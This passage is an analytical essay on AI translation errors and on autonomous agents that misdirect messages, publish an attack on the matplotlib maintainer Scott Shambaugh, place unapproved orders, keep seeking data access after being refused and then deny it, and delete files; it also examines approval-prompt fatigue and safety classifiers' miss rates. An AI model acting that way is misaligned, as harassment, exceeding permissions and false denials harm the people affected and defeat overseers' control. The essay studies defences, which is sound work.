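Every kind of help except the highlights significantly improved people's decisions, and the question table helped most. The two kinds that directly judged the translation made participants change their minds more often, but also led more of them to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Participants were better at recognising good translations than bad ones, though recognising bad ones is more useful here. Only 25 of the 73 participants scored above 70% overall, where guessing would average 50%.

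The study used artificial errors and an imaginary neighbour, so it can't show how often people would catch a real mistake. A more basic limit is that the participants could read the source but not the translation. The Israeli police could read only the translation, so they could not have understood a backtranslation into Arabic.

The results apply much better to the author. If Facebook had shown Siddaramaiah's staff a backtranslation before publishing the English version, they would have read in Kannada that the chief minister had died. The author is the one person who knows what the message was supposed to mean, and would see how it had been altered. The backtranslation could contain or hide a mistake, and few people would check every post in ten languages, but checking seems worth the trouble for an official account.

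### Stricter rules for threats, deaths and slurs

Withholding every doubtful translation would also block many good ones. Suppose a platform shows a million translations a day, of which 1,000 are badly wrong, and its quality estimator flags 95% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Withholding everything flagged would block 950 bad translations and 99,900 good ones.

Suppose that 5,000 of the million translations contain a threat, a death or a slur, and that 200 of those are badly wrong. Applying the same strict setting only to those 5,000 would catch 190 bad translations, but also 480 good ones. (All these figures are illustrative.) The other 800 bad translations would still get through, but they are less likely to get someone arrested. The check is run on the output, so it works even when the original was an innocent greeting.

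| Altered message | Could the recipient check the original? | Would a check for threats, deaths and slurs pick it out? |
|---|---|---|
| "Good morning" as "attack them" | Only with an Arabic speaker | Yes |
| The chief minister "passed away" | Only with a Kannada speaker | Yes |
| The garage's insults | Yes, by playing the recording | Yes |
| Mangione "shoots himself" | Yes, by opening the alerts | Yes |
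| Littler wins the final | Yes, by opening the alerts | No |

Some checks could be more specific. Software could flag a post that announces the death of the person posting it, since such a post is nearly always a mistake or a joke. In the Instagram case, the software could have checked whether any word in the original corresponded to "terrorists".

Once the software has picked out a message, the platform has to decide how to handle it. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025), a review of research on ordinary users of machine translation, cites a 2010 study by Miyabe and Yoshino in which hiding possibly flawed translations made users uncomfortable. The review concludes that people prefer warnings and guidance to blocking. But a threat introduced by mistranslation can harm the sender, so the reader's preference shouldn't settle the matter. A platform could replace the doubtful word with a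 notice that it may be a threat and that a speaker of the language should read the original. That would preserve a genuine threat for investigation without presenting a guess as the sender's words.

Blocking a translation can also be too crude. A commenter on Language Log said that Facebook translated a standard Hebrew holiday greeting as "Merry Christmas" for months, even at Passover, and that after complaints it stopped translating the greeting altogether.

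## Agents that send messages to the wrong people

An agent that sends messages by itself can send accurate information to people who should never have received it, or publish something offensive before anybody has read it, and both happened in 2026.

### Shane Mac's bank balances in Slack

Shane Mac, chief executive of the startup XMTP Labs, began using Grok Bot in August 2026. Grok Bot is an agent from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI that keeps working while its user is away. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint, Mac had two bots. One, named "Personal CFO", could read his bank accounts. The other, "Chief of Staff", had access to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service.

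In a case reported in early October, a bot posted a CEO's personal finances in his company's Slack under his name. The CEO, Mac, had asked for a monthly summary that would go only to him, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, an Austrian report based on the German magazine t3n. The post showed the balances of his checking and savings accounts, the costs of a house project, and his regular payments for Netflix and car insurance. Other executives could see it for about two hours. An employee alerted Mac to the post and included a screenshot.

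Mac told the Journal, "I thought I had things set up as separate". He had separated the bots' permissions. Personal CFO couldn't post in Slack and Chief of Staff couldn't read the bank accounts, so neither could have caused the leak alone. But the bots could pass information to each other, and Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, reports that they shared one cloud computer.

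SpaceXAI had designed its bots to work together. Its launch announcement, quoted in *Grok Bot* (Tsai, 2026), describes employees running a "chief of staff" bot that manages specialist bots for jobs such as expenses and recruiting. The names Mac gave his bots fit that pattern, though it is unclear whether he had put one in charge of the other.

Accounts differ on why the bots, once they had access to Slack, chose the wrong channel. Mac wrote that his agent had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly", and Mint reports that it confused chat groups with similar names. Heute reports that one bot had the title "CFO", so the other treated the executives' channel as suitable. The confusion and the title could both have contributed. Mac also said that nobody had prompted the post. This is consistent with his first explanation if the ambiguous instruction was the standing request for a monthly summary,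 which the bots then carried out by themselves.

Even a low error rate adds up over time. If a bot looks up the destination for a monthly report and picks the right chat 99% of the time (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one misdirected report in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. If Mac had chosen his private chat once and the software had stored its address, later reports would not have depended on how a bot interpreted a name.

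The protections on the bank accounts did not help. PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026) explains that Grok's connections are read-only and go through Plaid, a service that links apps to bank accounts, so Grok never receives the user's bank login. This protects the money and the password, but it does not stop a bot from disclosing a balance it can read.

Removing the post stopped new people from seeing it, but the executives had already read it, and the removal did not affect the employee's screenshot. Mac disconnected his personal accounts from the bots, and the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem. Both steps reduce the risk of another leak.

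According to Webull, Musk had promised in August to a user who was thinking of connecting a bank account, "If Grok Bot messes up, we will make you whole". SpaceXAI could keep that promise after a mistaken payment by refunding the money, but it can't undo an executive finding out how much money Mac has.

### Three lawyers in one email thread

In July 2026 a user who had approached three lawyers for quotes reported that ChatGPT had put them all in the same email thread. This is one user's own account, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

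All three lawyers were meant to get the email, unlike the executives in Mac's company, but they shouldn't have been able to see each other. Each could now tell that the client was comparing offers and who the competitors were, and a lawyer who replied to everyone would reveal a price to the other two. The client couldn't take the email back but could ask different lawyers, whereas Mac can't replace the people who saw his balances.

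A confirmation screen listing the three names might not have prevented this, because every name was correct. The screen would also have needed to show that all three people would see one another's addresses.

### An agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. As a maintainer, he helps decide which proposed changes to accept into the project's code. In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had set this task aside to help beginners learn.

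The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. The post was about 1,100 words long and accused him of prejudice. PC Gamer quotes Shambaugh as saying that it presented the rejection as oppression. Willison (2026) documented the exchange at the time in *12th February 2026*.

Shambaugh spent hours that day drafting his own account, and he thought publishing it had limited the damage for the time being. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. His reply would have missed many of the people who read the attack first.

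Ars Technica, a technology news site, then created a second false record when it published an article about the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It later admitted that AI had generated them, and it withdrew the article with a brief statement. Shambaugh asked for a fuller explanation, because readers could take the withdrawal to mean that the attack had not happened.

### What the operator did

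The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the later post in which Shambaugh published the operator's statement. The operator describes setting up an OpenClaw agent (the same software that Summer Yue used on her inbox) to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator also told it to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

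The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator only told it to "act more professional" and left it running. As written, one sentence of the operator's statement says the operator did tell the agent what to say. The most likely explanation seems to be a missing "not", since the surrounding sentences are all denials.

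In its personality file, the agent was described as a "scientific programming God" and told not to "stand down" when it was right. The file also included the instruction "Don't be an asshole", which, like Yue's instruction to wait, had no effect. It isn't clear who wrote which lines, because OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file.

Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, the chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and the chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI at 5%. His main evidence against a human author, presented in a post about the forensic evidence, is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This makes a human author unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about who had the idea, because an operator could have sent one instruction and left the agent to run.

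If the operator's account is true, the most useful change would have been to let the agent write blog posts but not publish them without the operator's approval. This would not have helped if the operator wanted the attack, because the operator would have approved the post. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh.

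### Four errors and the checks that fit them

An agent can send a message to the wrong recipient, with the wrong content, at the wrong time, or without authority. The Mac and Shambaugh cases illustrate the first two errors.

Mint reports that Annica Benning, who works in communications in San Francisco, had an agent from the startup Instinct arrange her dinners during a trip to New York. The agent booked a table for an evening when she already had plans, although it had information about them. She then had to have it cancel the booking and ask the restaurant to waive a fee of $50 a head, which the restaurant agreed to do.

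Semafor reports that a student in Manchester had seven agents organising a networking event while three people supervised them. One agent lost its email access after it placed a £1,426 catering order that nobody had approved.

| Error | Check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | Show the resolved names and addresses | The names are right, but the people should not see each other |
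| Wrong content | Compare the content with the audience | A false claim looks like ordinary criticism |
| Wrong time | Hold the message before sending it | Nobody looks at it before the hold ends |
| No authority to send | Allow the agent to draft but not send | The agent has another way to send |

A resolved address is the one the software will use after interpreting a nickname or group name. When two groups have similar names, asking "Send to Finance Leads, 9 members, including people at your company?" gives the user a better chance of noticing a mistake than asking "Send to Finance?"

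Names without addresses can be misleading even in a short list. Shalini Dinesh, a mother in Austin, used Meta's agent Muse to organise her son's birthday party. According to Mint, Muse treated two invited children with the same first name as one child and counted only one as coming. She found the error by checking the list herself.

A person won't be present to check every automated report, but software can compare each message's destination with earlier ones and hold any message addressed somewhere new. If the first two monthly summaries had gone to Mac's private chat, software could have held a third addressed to a company channel without judging its content.

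A content check needs both the text and the list of readers. For a blog post, it could require somebody to read any text that accuses a named private person before it is published. This would have had a good chance of stopping the attack on Shambaugh. It would also delay fair criticism, but a few hours would hardly matter for a blog post about matplotlib.

Holding a message helps with timing only if the hold ends for a good reason. A fixed ten-minute wait would not have helped Benning if she was asleep. The agent could have waited until she confirmed she was free, or checked her calendar again just before booking.

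Draft-only permission has to cover every way of sending, because an agent that can't send email may still be able to send the same text in the description of a calendar invitation. A similar gap may explain a purchase Instinct made for Benning. It normally sent her an approval link before using her credit card, but it bought a bikini that she says she had never approved. She believes it could skip the link because it paid with store credit.

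It is sometimes hard to tell whether an AI feature has sent someone another person's information or made it up. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, describes a Meta employee who was discussing fishing conditions with Muse when it gave him balances for accounts at two financial companies, although he had never shared any bank details with it. Muse may have disclosed another user's balances or invented the figures. Meta attributed many such messages to hallucination, meaning text that the model invents, but Reuters could not determine which explanation was right.

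### Why a harmless draft can be harmful in another channel

Mac's financial summary was accurate, polite and exactly what he had asked for. It would have been useful in his private chat and was harmful only because it was posted in Slack, so a filter that checked just for insults, threats or false statements would have let it through. MJ Rathbun's complaint would likewise have been little more than an odd private note if the agent had sent it only to its operator.

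An agent therefore can't approve a draft once and treat it as safe everywhere. The software should check who is in the channel right before it sends the message. A chat that had three members when Mac set up the bot might have 30 by the time it posts. The software also has to repeat the check whenever it copies the text somewhere else.

An unsent draft can still leak if an agent saves it in a shared folder, where everyone with access can read it. In Mac's case, Chief of Staff may have had access to anything that Personal CFO left on the shared cloud computer.

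One way to deal with this is for the software to mark everything a bot writes after reading Mac's bank accounts as "for Mac only", and to keep the mark attached when another bot receives the text. Chief of Staff could still have read the summary, but the software would have refused to post it in Slack. The rule works even if the bot rewords the figures, because it covers all of the bot's later output.

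That also makes it restrictive. After reading the summary, Chief of Staff could not post the lunch menu in Slack either until it started a new session without the financial data. This inconvenience gives users a good reason to keep personal and work bots separate.

### Testing what an agent will disclose

One of the student's agents, which ran on OpenClaw with a model from Anthropic, had offered Semafor's reporter an "exclusive" about the networking event. As a small test, the reporter asked for the names of the other journalists it had contacted. The agent refused, saying that media lists were confidential. When the reporter then asked for the raw logs of its actions, the agent handed over names of journalists and some of its email exchanges with them.

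The agent had the right rule but misapplied it. It refused a request for a "list" but disclosed the same names when they were part of a log. The student, Khubair Nazir, said his agents couldn't tell a public conversation from a private one. Better instructions might have covered logs too, but a reporter could then have asked for a summary, a calendar or a draft. It would have been safer to prevent the agent that talked to journalists from reading its correspondence with the others.

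One conversation is too little to estimate how often such disclosures happen. If this exchange counts as one disclosure in one attempt, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, at the 95% confidence level. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse, but these also can't show how often such actions happen, because employees chose what to report and the number of conversations without a problem is unknown.

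A tester could measure how often an agent discloses sensitive facts by giving it a mailbox that contains both ordinary and sensitive ones, and asking it to write to somebody who needs only the ordinary ones. The tester would count the messages that contained a sensitive fact and those that left out something the recipient needed. Without the second count, an agent that sent nothing would get a perfect score. Telling a 5% disclosure rate from a 10% one would require about 430 tasks for each agent, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

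The test would also have to vary the recipient while keeping the facts the same. An agent that refuses to give a salary to anyone is not distinguishing between recipients, because the payroll department needs that information.

### Whether a draft-only agent is still useful

Many people want an agent because it sends messages without asking. Shambaugh quotes Dania Durnas, a writer at the security company Aikido, who argues that trying to make OpenClaw safe removes what makes it useful and leaves the user with "ChatGPT with extra steps". Tsai guesses that most people will give up caution to get results.

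The objection is partly right. Dinesh's agent texted each parent a release form for the paintball venue and advice on clothing. If she had needed to approve every message, she might as well have sent them herself. A draft-only agent also can't answer a routine question overnight, and someone who has to approve a hundred drafts may start approving them out of habit.

An agent's permission to send messages can depend on the recipient, though Durnas considers only agents that can send anything or nothing. Suppose an agent writes 100 messages a week, of which 60 go to its owner, 25 to regular contacts about routine matters, and 15 to groups or strangers. If reading a draft takes 20 seconds, reviewing all of them takes 33 minutes. Reviewing only the 15 to groups or strangers takes five minutes, and the owner probably reads them more carefully.

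| Recipient | Suitable permission |
|---|---|
| The owner's private chat | Send |
| A restaurant or shop, within a spending limit | Send |
| A regular contact, about a routine matter | Send, but hold anything with financial or medical data |
| A company channel or a new group | Draft only |
| The public, when the text names a private person | Draft only |

Under these rules, Personal CFO could still have sent Mac his monthly report, but the Slack post would have waited for his approval. Benning's agent could still have negotiated with the restaurant. MJ Rathbun could have kept proposing code changes, but its operator would have had to publish the attack personally.

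The software has to enforce an agent's permissions, because the agent's promise is not enough. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* describes research by NewCore, a security company. A NewCore employee turned down a Grok Bot's offers of recurring tasks four times in an afternoon, and the bot replied that it would stop offering. The next morning it tried to open the company's email, calendar and Slack anyway. Over five days, two bots made 31 such attempts without approval, and one denied making any requests.

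The attempts came from a background check-in feature, which SpaceXAI now lets organisations turn off but leaves on by default. NewCore blocked all 31 because its agents' requests go through a gateway, a separate program that rejects any request nobody approves within three minutes. The gateway is NewCore's own product, so the company had a reason to publicise the result. The gateway controlled access to data here, but it could also check each message's recipient and let only permitted messages through.

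Recipient rules don't prevent every disclosure. A regular contact may be the wrong person for a particular message, and an agent may classify a sensitive matter as routine. The owner also has to keep the list of permitted recipients up to date, since a colleague who leaves for a competitor stays on it until somebody removes them.

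## How often agents act irreversibly, and whether approval prompts stop them

Incidents like the leak of Mac's bank balances and the PocketOS deletion show what agents can get wrong, but not how often they do. The usual protection is to ask a person to approve each risky step, and its value depends on how many bad steps that person would stop. Researchers have started to measure how often agents make these mistakes and how often people stop them, though most of the figures come from companies that sell agents.

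### One tool call in 125

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API. Claude classified each call from its context, such as the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation. It judged about 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) irreversible. Of all calls, it judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had some human involvement. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

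The 0.8% includes irreversible actions that were correct. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which is usually what the agent's owner wanted. The study didn't count the harmful cases, in which an action is both irreversible and wrong.

A small share of calls can still affect a large share of tasks. If an agent makes 100 calls in a task and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible call is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. But irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of agents. A customer-service agent may send emails all day, while a coding agent may work for weeks without taking an irreversible step. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many small calls, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. If an email agent reads one message and sends one reply, half of its calls are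 irreversible.

With almost a million calls, errors in Claude's ratings matter much more than sampling error. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude correctly marks 90% of the irreversible calls as irreversible but also marks 0.5% of the reversible ones that way. The true share of irreversible calls would then be about 0.34%, and most of the calls it marked would be reversible. If it instead caught only half of the irreversible calls and never marked a reversible one, the true share would be 1.6%. Anthropic checked the ratings against internal data where it could, but privacy restrictions prevented its researchers from inspecting customers' data by hand.

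The context of a call also lacks some of the information needed to judge whether the action can be reversed. Almost any rater would have judged PocketOS's volume deletion irreversible, but Railway had a copy. Some of the riskiest calls in the sample were probably safety tests with nothing real at stake. The data also cover only one company's models and end in early 2026.

### 188 cases and no denominator

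Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products, so it benefits if companies worry about such damage. That is a reason to check how it chose the cases before relying on the total.

Even a complete collection of failures would not give a failure rate, because nobody counted the tasks that went well. The 188 failures would mean a rate of about one in 53,000 if they came from 10 million tasks, but about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Such collections probably also miss incidents that companies kept quiet and small losses that nobody reported.

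How often agents cause irreversible harm per task remains unknown. Anthropic doesn't know how many of the actions it sampled did harm, and Cyera counted harmful cases without counting how many actions the agents took in total. Combining the two figures wouldn't give a rate, because they cover different agents.

### Why people stop reading prompts

The interface designer Aza Raskin argues in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, a 2007 essay in A List Apart, that confirmation boxes fail because people form habits. After clicking "OK" on the same question hundreds of times, people no longer treat the click as a decision. They close a window and confirm in a single movement, and notice a mistake only after making it.

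Raskin thinks louder warnings make this worse, because people hurry to get rid of them. He also criticises warnings that demand effort. The online game Guild Wars required players to type a character's name before deleting it, which he says made them concentrate on the typing rather than on whether they wanted to delete the character. He proposes replacing warnings with undo.

Platt made a similar complaint in 2005 in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, comparing confirmation boxes to the boy who cried wolf. He wrote that he had never seen anyone click "No" in relief. Both essays rely on experience and argument, not measurements.

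An agent's approval prompt has one advantage over a confirmation box such as "Are you sure you want to quit?", which only repeats a choice the user has just made. The agent's prompt describes a step that the agent chose, which the user may not have expected. But the important part may be a few characters in a long command, and someone who has just approved 40 harmless commands has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

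### What a 97% approval rate can't show

Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many people approve commands reflexively.

A high approval rate may also mean that most requests are fine. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests deserve a refusal. A perfect reviewer approves the other 980, or 98%. Someone who refuses 20 requests at random also approves 98%, but on average catches fewer than one of the 20 bad ones.

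Users are much more critical of Claude's plans for whole tasks, and reject 39% of them. This suggests that they read at least some of what they approve. But they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in plans.

Users' attempts to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any command written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed.

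In its February study, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work, and argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action.

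Watching an agent works well when a long job goes wrong gradually, since the user can stop it and repair the damage. It protects much less against a single irreversible command, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's volume in nine seconds.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

To test whether people notice a harmful request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it told them was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

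The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. A classifier that Anthropic had built to replace routine prompts blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also counted the commands that only one of them stopped, and the rest of this table follows from the totals:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

These testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (bottom row), or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16, so these commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

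Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits Raskin's argument, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, but they worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose company's database is at stake might read more closely. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result, because fewer prompts let its agents work for longer. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these objections to explain easily, but some careful engineers may have a catch rate higher than 13.6%.

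Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong.

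### How the classifier decides

Anthropic calls the replacement for routine prompts auto mode, and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Like Cursor's Auto-review, it lets many actions run without asking anyone. Anthropic describes three levels:

1. Actions that only read or search files run immediately, as do commands that the user has specifically allowed.
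2. Changes to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can normally review them in the project's version history.
3. The classifier checks everything else before it runs.

The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence whether it classifies a deletion as safe. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, mainly because an attacker could hide instructions in them. Without those results, it can't always determine where the agent got a piece of information. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier may have no way to check whether that ID came from a search or the agent invented it.

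It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it considers the action again and reasons through the decision. Anthropic published the error rates after each stage:

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

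The second stage removes nearly all of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. That may be worthwhile for routine work, since users would soon turn off a check that raised false alarms on one action in twelve. It is harder to justify for an action that nobody can undo.

The 17% is also imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, with about nine misses. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

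In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the shared version history. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorise it. Rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this caused more problems than it solved.

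Some dangerous actions are easier to recognise. Anthropic's rules block an agent from searching for other credentials after a login fails, which is close to what PocketOS's agent did. In another case, Claude failed to upload a report to one of Anthropic's internal drives, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

After the safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks, Anthropic improved the classifier, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The 17% from the earlier cases and the 11% from the study with testers were each measured on a different set of actions, so only the 12% and 7% are directly comparable.

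Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a far worse test result, an 81% miss rate for auto mode across 128 scenarios that involved running and deploying software with ambiguous permissions. Many risky changes never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing project files.

Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Most people would recognise the 52 actions in Anthropic's test as mistakes, since employees had refused them or somebody had flagged them afterwards, but people may disagree about an ambiguous permission. The result also shows a weakness in the second level. A project may contain settings for a live service, and if another program applies changes to them automatically, the damage can spread before anyone looks at the version history.

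Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be worse than approval prompts for someone who reads every request carefully, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Ten careful reviews or a thousand quick ones

Suppose an agent takes N actions, a share e of them is harmful, and reviewers catch a share d of the harmful ones. The number of harmful actions that go ahead is

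N·e·(1 − d)

If an agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% are harmful, the user has ten to catch. A user who reviews all 1,000 and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones, like the testers in Anthropic's study, lets 8.6 through on average. At the 5% catch rate seen later in sessions, the user lets 9.5 through.

The user could instead review ten actions carefully. Let k be the share of harmful actions that are among those ten, and c the share of these that careful review catches. Then N·e·(1 − k·c) go ahead, and the ten careful reviews are better whenever

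k·c > d

If careful review catches 90%, k only has to exceed about 15%. In other words, the ten careful reviews win if the shortlist contains at least two of the ten harmful actions. At three minutes each they take half an hour, while 1,000 quick reviews take 50 minutes at three seconds each. (The 1%, the 90% and the times are illustrative.)

| What the person reviews | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that go ahead |
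|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, quickly | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Ten chosen at random, carefully | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Ten that include half of the harmful ones, carefully | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| The 12 that a classifier flags, carefully | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Carefully reading a random selection of actions is almost useless, so which actions the reviewer sees matters more than how carefully they read them. The last row uses the error rates of Anthropic's classifier, which would flag about eight of the harmful actions and four harmless ones. If the software blocked all 12, only 1.7 harmful actions would go ahead. A reviewer can release the four harmless actions but will occasionally release a harmful one too.

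A product could also build the shortlist from irreversible actions. Anthropic found that these made up 0.8% of tool calls, or about eight in every 1,000, which is few enough to read carefully.

Inattentive review also undermines the earlier example of a feature that deletes junk files. A correct deletion saved 1 minute, a wrong one with no recovery cost 1,000 minutes, and a prompt took 0.1 minutes. If the user always answers correctly, the feature is worth having even if the model is right only slightly more than 10% of the time, because the user stops every wrong deletion. If the user approves all the correct deletions but catches only 13.6% of the wrong ones, the feature is worthwhile only if

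p − (1 − p) × 0.864 × 1,000 − 0.1 > 0

which requires p to be about 99.9%. That is practically the same accuracy the model would need if the feature never asked at all.

### Training models not to destroy data

Developers can also reduce e, the share of harmful actions, by changing the model. To measure the reduction, they need to let an agent make mistakes safely. ToolEmu, a 2023 research method, used a language model to imitate tools such as an email account, so an agent could attempt a dangerous action without affecting anything real. However, an imitation may respond differently from the real tool.

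OpenAI has a more specific test for its coding agent, Codex. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which documents the model's safety tests, explains that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run commands that destroy work. Codex models were more likely to attempt this when they found changes the user had made during the task. An agent that finds unexpected edits may treat them as errors and restore the earlier version, erasing the user's work.

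OpenAI therefore had a second model play a user during training and make edits that conflicted with the agent's work. The agent received a reward if it finished without reverting those edits. A new test then measured how well each model preserved users' changes and avoided destructive actions.

| Model | Score for avoiding destructive actions | Training or instructions described |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 66% | None |
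| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70% | None |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 75% | Training with the simulated user |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76% | Training with the simulated user |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88% | The same training, plus instructions to ask about conflicting edits |

The GPT-5.2-Codex score comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). The blogger thezvi gives the GPT-5.3-Codex score in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and points out that the model still fails to avoid 12% of destructive actions.

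The scores have improved, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the training. The score had already risen four points before OpenAI described any such training, and it rose another five when the company introduced it. GPT-5.2-Codex had the same kind of training and gained only one more point, which could easily be chance unless the test has thousands of cases. The largest gain came with GPT-5.3-Codex, but some of it may be due to better instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the ones added to Codex's command-line tool.

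The test also closely resembles the training. A model that has learned to leave a user's edits alone should do well on the test, but may not have learned to check whether a cloud volume holds live data. Measuring how well a model handles deleting volumes, emptying inboxes or sending messages would require testing those actions.

### What a better score means for a product

If two models have the same permissions and do the same kind of work, the one with the higher score is probably safer. But the test covers a particular kind of mistake, and many coding tasks give an agent no reason to delete anything, so the 12% does not mean that GPT-5.3-Codex destroys data in 12% of ordinary tasks.

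*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) describes several user reports from July 2026 about a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI, reported that Sol had deleted nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost a production database after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked. OpenAI had already identified unauthorised destructive actions as a form of misalignment in its June safety documentation for the model.

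According to Vaughan, every reported deletion happened in Codex's full-access mode, which has no sandbox. By default, Codex limits file changes to the current project and blocks network access. Those limits would have kept Sol away from most of Shumer's files, regardless of its test score. The reports don't prove that the sandbox prevents all such losses, because people who turn it off may also give the agent riskier work, and a file lost inside a project is less likely to attract attention.

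According to the news aggregator 0dev, OpenAI responded by telling Codex not to reuse system environment variables, which are named settings that programs share, such as the location of the user's home folder. A clean-up script that reuses one of these for a temporary folder may delete the wrong location. OpenAI also strengthened the automatic checks on deletion commands and gave the model more safety training.

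In September 2026 OpenAI reported that, in realistic browsing and workplace tests, its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how often Astra still destroys something, and the result can't be compared directly with the Codex scores.

A safer model can encourage people to take more risks. The failure rate on OpenAI's test fell from 34% for GPT-5-Codex to 12% for GPT-5.3-Codex. If users responded by giving the agent three times as many risky tasks without supervision, the expected number of failures would rise from 34 in 100 tasks to 36 in 300.

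## Undo, delay and compensation

An approval prompt works only if somebody spots a mistake before it happens. Undo, delay and compensation give people a chance to deal with the mistake afterwards, but only if developers have arranged to keep the old state, hold the action back or offset its effects.

### Soft delete and snapshots

A program soft-deletes a record by marking it, usually with the time of deletion, and omitting marked records from its lists and searches. A clean-up job later removes records marked more than, say, 30 days ago.

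The period has to be longer than people take to notice the loss. Suppose this takes m days on average and follows an exponential distribution, so that most people notice fairly soon and a few much later. The share of mistaken deletions that people notice within w days is then

1 − e^(−w/m)

With a 30-day recovery period, people would notice 95% of mistaken deletions in time if they take 10 days on average, but only 15% if they take 180. Thirty days may be more than enough for an inbox but far too short for tax records that their owner opens once a year.

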